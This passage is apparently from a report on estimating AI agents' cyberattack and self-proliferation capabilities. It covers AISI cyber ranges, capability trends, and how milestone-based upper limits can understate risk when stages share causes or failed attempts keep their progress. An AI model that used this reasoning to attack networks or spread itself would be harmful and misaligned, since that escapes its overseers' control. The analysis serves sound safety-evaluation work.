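Nobody could have predicted "never" and "every time" from these scores. The first two rows allow for a large difference over a long attack. If an attack needed twenty successful steps, it would work 4% of the time with an 85% success rate per step and every time with a 100% rate. But this calculation requires the number of steps and the difficulty of each, and an analyst knows neither for a network without a planted route.

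The last row shows that the newer model was hardly better than the older one at evading detection. Evasion matters less when no security team is watching, but against an active team it could be the stage that decides whether the attack succeeds. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's capabilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The improvement on a defended network could therefore be much smaller than on Zero Energy.

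Forecasts based on the trend have mostly been too low. AISI tracks the length, in human working time, of the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI had also expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for longer than it did.

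Stage values can go out of date even without a new release. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, another AISI range. It got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial systems. The next version completed the range in 3 of 10 runs. An expert panel that started work after the first result could easily have published its estimates after the second.

### What failed milestones prove

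Evaluators sometimes multiply stage probabilities to show that success is very unlikely. If an AI agent never completes a task in testing, its success rate could be 1 in 20 or 1 in 20 million, and telling these apart with full runs would take far too long. So evaluators split the task into milestones, start the agent at each one from a prepared state, and multiply the upper limits on its success rates. In attack-tree terms, the milestones are the leaves of an AND node, and the product of their upper limits is an upper limit on the probability of the root.

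Phuong and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 for non-cybersecurity tasks related to whether an AI agent could spread and sustain itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examines one of their results. The task had four milestones, and two early Gemini models failed all ten tests at each. From these failures, Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one trial.

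The calculation starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely at each milestone. After ten failures at a milestone, the expected success rate is 1/12, and multiplying this rate across four milestones gives about 1 in 21,000. The upper limit is higher because it allows for bad luck in the tests. Given the starting assumption, there is a 97.5% probability that the true rate is below this limit.

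By the same method, ten failed runs of the whole task would have given a limit of about 28%, and forty would have given about 9%. The limit of 1 in 2,700 is lower almost entirely because it comes from multiplying, which is justified only if the milestones don't share a hidden cause. Suppose an agent passes all four milestones on days when some piece of software works, and none on other days. Then its chance of completing the task is the same as its chance of passing one milestone, and the forty failed tests are no stronger evidence than forty failed runs of the whole task.

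#### Prepared starting points

Højmark and colleagues found in 2024 that estimates based on milestones can be lower than the true end-to-end success rate, so using them as an upper limit could understate the risk.

The chain rule requires the probability that an agent passes the third milestone given that it passed the first two. A test that starts from a prepared state measures something slightly different, because an agent that got there by itself may have learned useful things on the way, such as how the machines are named. It may also have chosen an approach that suits its strengths, while a prepared state commits the agent to the evaluator's approach. Experts who estimate a kill chain face the same problem when they consider a stage separately from the stages before it.

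A limit holds only if the success rate from the prepared state is at least as high as it would be after any history the agent could have in real use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the milestone tests don't check it.

#### What a failure costs

An attacker or an AI agent can also try more than once, and the paper's main contribution is to work out what we can conclude from forty failures about a whole series of attempts. This depends on how much progress is lost when an attempt fails.

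If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs an unbroken run of successes. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, a failure costs it only one attempt. For a small success rate p at each of k milestones, and B attempts in total, the chance of finishing is roughly

```
back to the beginning after each failure:   B × p^k
all progress kept:                          (B × p)^k / k!
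```

Here an attempt means one try at one milestone, and k! is k × (k − 1) × ... × 1. With four milestones, a 5% success rate at each, and 20 attempts in total, an exact calculation puts the chance of completing all four at about 1 in 10,000 if each failure erases all progress and 1 in 63 if failures erase none.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to the record of forty failures. An evaluator can say with 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of finishing is at most 1% for up to 185 attempts if each failure sends it back to the start, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress. Ruling out success over a long campaign takes far more evidence. Showing that the chance of finishing within a million attempts is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 1,200 failed tests in the first case and about 16 million in the second.

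An intrusion can resemble either case, depending on whether the defenders notice the attacker and shut them out. Nobody could shut the agent out on The Last Ones, so its attack was much closer to the second case, and a few failures at each step would have been weak evidence that the agent could never finish.

The limits also hold only if the agent can't skip a milestone or reach the goal another way, so one missing branch can invalidate the calculation. On a network like Zero Energy, evaluators would not have known which milestones to test.
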